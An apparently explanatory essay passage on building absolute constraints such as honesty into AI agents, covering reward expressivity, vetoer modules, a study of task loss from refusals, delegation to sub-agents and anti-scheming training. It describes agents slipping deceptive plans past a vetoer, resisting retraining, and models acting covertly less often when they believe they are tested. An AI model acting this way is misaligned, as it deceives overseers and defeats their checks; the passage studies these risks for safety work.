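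### Writing the refusal into an objective

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train such an agent. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to collect more reward in total. In the standard version, the reward is *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the present state and action (and perhaps the next state). A designer who wants an honest agent can subtract 50 from the reward whenever the agent lies. If the reward depends on states alone, the states have to record the lie, as the firm's outcomes had to.

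A Markov reward cannot express every reasonable rule. Suppose an agent must tell two clients, one after the other, how long a job will take. It may say six weeks or ten, but it must give both the same answer. Let *V* be the total reward, with the answer to each client in order. If the state records only which client is present, each answer earns a fixed reward, so

$$V(6,6) + V(10,10) = V(6,10) + V(10,6)$$

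A Markov reward therefore can't make both consistent pairs of answers earn more than both inconsistent ones. David Abel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no Markov reward works for some tasks of this kind, whether the designer specifies a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories (complete histories of states and actions). In this example, the designer can easily fix the problem by including what the agent told the first client in the state.

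Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) later found that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks in three other classes, which are tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and tasks that depend on what *could* happen as well as what does. The rule "Never be in a position where nobody could shut you down" belongs to the last class. To apply it, the designer has to know both what the agent did and what other people could have done.

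Instead of a Markov reward, a designer can use a utility function over whole trajectories, which is far more flexible. For example, utility could be the money earned minus 50 for every lie, or minus 50 for every pair of conflicting statements. Shah used this same flexibility to show that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so knowing that an agent maximises one is informative only if the function is simple.

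The designer can also impose a constraint on policies and let the agent maximise reward within it. The constraint might forbid lying at every step, or limit the expected number of lies over a whole run. Only the first reliably stops an agent from telling one lie now to prevent five later. An agent whose utility function subtracts 50 for every lie would tell that lie. An agent that receives a reward of −50 per lie may also tell it, depending on how much it discounts the future. If each step reduces the weight of a reward by 10 percent, the agent lies to prevent five lies 15 steps away, but not 16 steps away. Designers usually choose a discount rate for other reasons, so the rate would be an odd way to decide whether an agent may lie to prevent lies.

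### What absolute constraints might achieve

Barrington, whose rounding rule tells an agent how much risk of breaking a duty to take, claims four safety benefits for absolute constraints.

The first is protection against an agent whose goals are wrong. If an AI system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is far more likely to be mistaken than to have correctly worked out what its designers want. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that they want this and a one in a thousand chance that the system's goals wrongly favour it. The odds that the system is mistaken are then a million to one, so forbidding the act loses almost nothing in expectation.

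A constraint could also prevent a catastrophe that really would maximise value by the agent's standards. Barrington imagines beings that turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans. A system that maximises well-being might replace humanity with them. Its designers could instead teach it that humans are worth more than any number of these beings, but it might find evidence against that belief or draw strange conclusions from it. It might decide, for example, that human DNA is what matters and fill the world with unconscious creatures that have it. A system with a constraint doesn't need a false belief, because it can accept that the replacement would be better and still refuse to carry it out.

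The third benefit is that an agent learning by trial and error could learn safely if it never tried the worst actions. The fourth is that an agent with a duty not to interfere with its shutdown button may prefer that nobody press it, so its designers don't have to make the agent exactly indifferent to shutdown.

Barrington suggests two ways of training such an agent. One is to punish it for the risk it takes, whatever the result. If a painkiller has a 50 percent chance of killing the patient, the agent loses reward for prescribing it even when the patient recovers. The other is to train two modules, a maximiser that proposes acts and a vetoer that blocks any with an unacceptable risk. Barrington argues that neither agent would learn to drop its constraints to maximise expected value, since the first would never gain reward by breaking them and the second's maximiser cannot act alone.

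That is a good answer to the worry that training in a profit-seeking environment will erode the constraint. But the maximiser learns which acts the vetoer blocks, and the vetoer may not block every forbidden act. Suppose the vetoer catches 99 percent of deceptive plans and its misses are independent. If the maximiser considers 100 deceptive plans, all more profitable than any honest one, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets past the vetoer. A better maximiser considers more plans, so the same vetoer is less likely to stop all the deceptive ones.

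### The price in completed tasks

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, measured what an agent loses by refusing in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. A vehicle moves around a 20-by-20 grid containing five victims and five hazard zones. The user assigns it one victim, whom it must reach within 45 units of time and then take to safety. Entering a hazard zone violates a norm. Each of five agents ran the same 1,000 random scenarios under two conditions. Moving into a hazard cell took six units of time in one condition and one unit, like any other move, in the other.

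The amoral agent pursues its assigned victim and ignores the norm. The utilitarian agent also ignores it, and picks up other victims on the way if this raises its score. The deontic agent pursues only its assigned victim and avoids hazards. The utilitarian-deontic agent avoids hazards and picks up other victims. The dutiful agent does the same unless the detour would make it miss its assigned victim.

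| Agent | Avoids hazards | Assigned tasks completed, slow hazards | Assigned tasks completed, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | no | lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Deontic | yes | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | relatively few | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | yes | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The three agents that avoid hazards never violated the norm. When hazards caused no delay, the deontic agent's task completion rate was 19 percentage points lower than the amoral agent's. When hazards slowed the vehicle, it was about 9 points higher. The amoral agent takes the shorter route without accounting for the delay, so this result isn't evidence that refusals improve task completion. An agent that planned well without the norm could always have chosen the safe route too, so it would have completed at least as many tasks as the deontic agent.

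The no-delay condition is therefore the better measure of how much refusing reduces an agent's performance. It also shows that other parts of the agent's design can reduce performance. The utilitarian-deontic agent's completion rate for assigned tasks was 30 points lower than the dutiful agent's, although both obeyed the norm, because it kept leaving its assigned victim to help others. It even rescued fewer people on average, 1.36 compared with 1.54.

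Hazard zones are much easier for an agent to avoid than deception. The programmers marked every forbidden cell, and the agent always knew when it was about to enter one, but nobody can mark every misleading sentence in advance. If designers penalise only false statements, an agent can still mislead a client by leaving out a crucial fact, and it has good reason to do so.

### Delegation and long-term goals

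An agent can also get a forbidden result by having something else produce it. In comments on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, Steven Byrnes notes that an agent that purely wants to be virtuous might still build a ruthless maximiser, by accident or because of how it defines virtue. A firm raises the same problem when it hires an unscrupulous manager to handle a later bid. The problem is probably worse for software, because copying a program or starting another one takes an agent much less effort than hiring a manager. A constraint against lying has to cover lies that the agent foreseeably causes others to tell on its behalf, and the designer must then decide how far down the chain of agents the constraint extends.

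Byrnes also discusses a hypothesis that a goal about the distant future would eventually "squash" any preference about how to act, even if the goal started out much weaker. One argument for it is that virtue and manipulation are vague ideas that an intelligent agent could reason away, while the future state of the world is easier to define. Byrnes doubts the hypothesis because an agent that cares about something would judge a plan to stop caring by its present preferences, and so would be unlikely to carry it out.

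This reply works only for an agent that cares whether it will be honest later. An agent that cares only about not lying now can agree to a change that will let it lie later, and it has a reason to agree if lying would serve a long-term goal it has. Giving the agent a lasting preference for honesty solves this problem but gives it a reason to resist retraining, which is one of the behaviours the designers wanted to prevent. A separate constraint against interfering with retraining could help, though that constraint would also have to last.

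Byrnes accepts that, other things equal, agents that care only about the distant future will have more influence on it than agents with other concerns. But that is almost true by definition, and other things needn't be equal, because people can decline to build such agents or limit the resources they can get. Even an agent with a single goal might create others with different ones, according to the original post. For example, an agent that wants only to map one branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, because they would need less supervision.

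### Rules on paper and trained behaviour

A utility function that penalises lies shows that refusing to lie can be consistent, but not that a trained system has that utility function, or any stable one. Training adjusts a system until it behaves well in the cases its developers test. A system that prefers not to deceive people and one that prefers not to get caught may behave identically in all of those cases, but differently when nobody is checking.

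Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, lists a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. It frames these as limits on the model's own actions, not as goals to promote. The model should respect them even if it expects to be retrained to break them later as a result. In the terms used earlier, these constraints are relative to both the agent and the time. They apply to flagrant cases, where the model knows or thinks it quite likely that it is doing the forbidden thing, so they roughly limit how much risk of a violation it may take.

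Honesty isn't on that list, but Anthropic wants the model to treat it as nearly absolute and to avoid even white lies. It also tells the model not to seek power in unauthorised ways. A late 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbids its models to preserve themselves or accumulate resources as ends in themselves. In the convergence argument, agents want resources as means, so that rule does little without OpenAI's further requirement that a model stay within the agreed scope of its task.

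A September 2025 study suggests that training can produce much of this behaviour, at least under test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues taught OpenAI's o3 model written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the share of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often reasoned about whether they were being tested, and they acted covertly less often when they believed they were. Some of the improvement may therefore come from trying to appear honest, a problem that the die-roll experiments also had with people.
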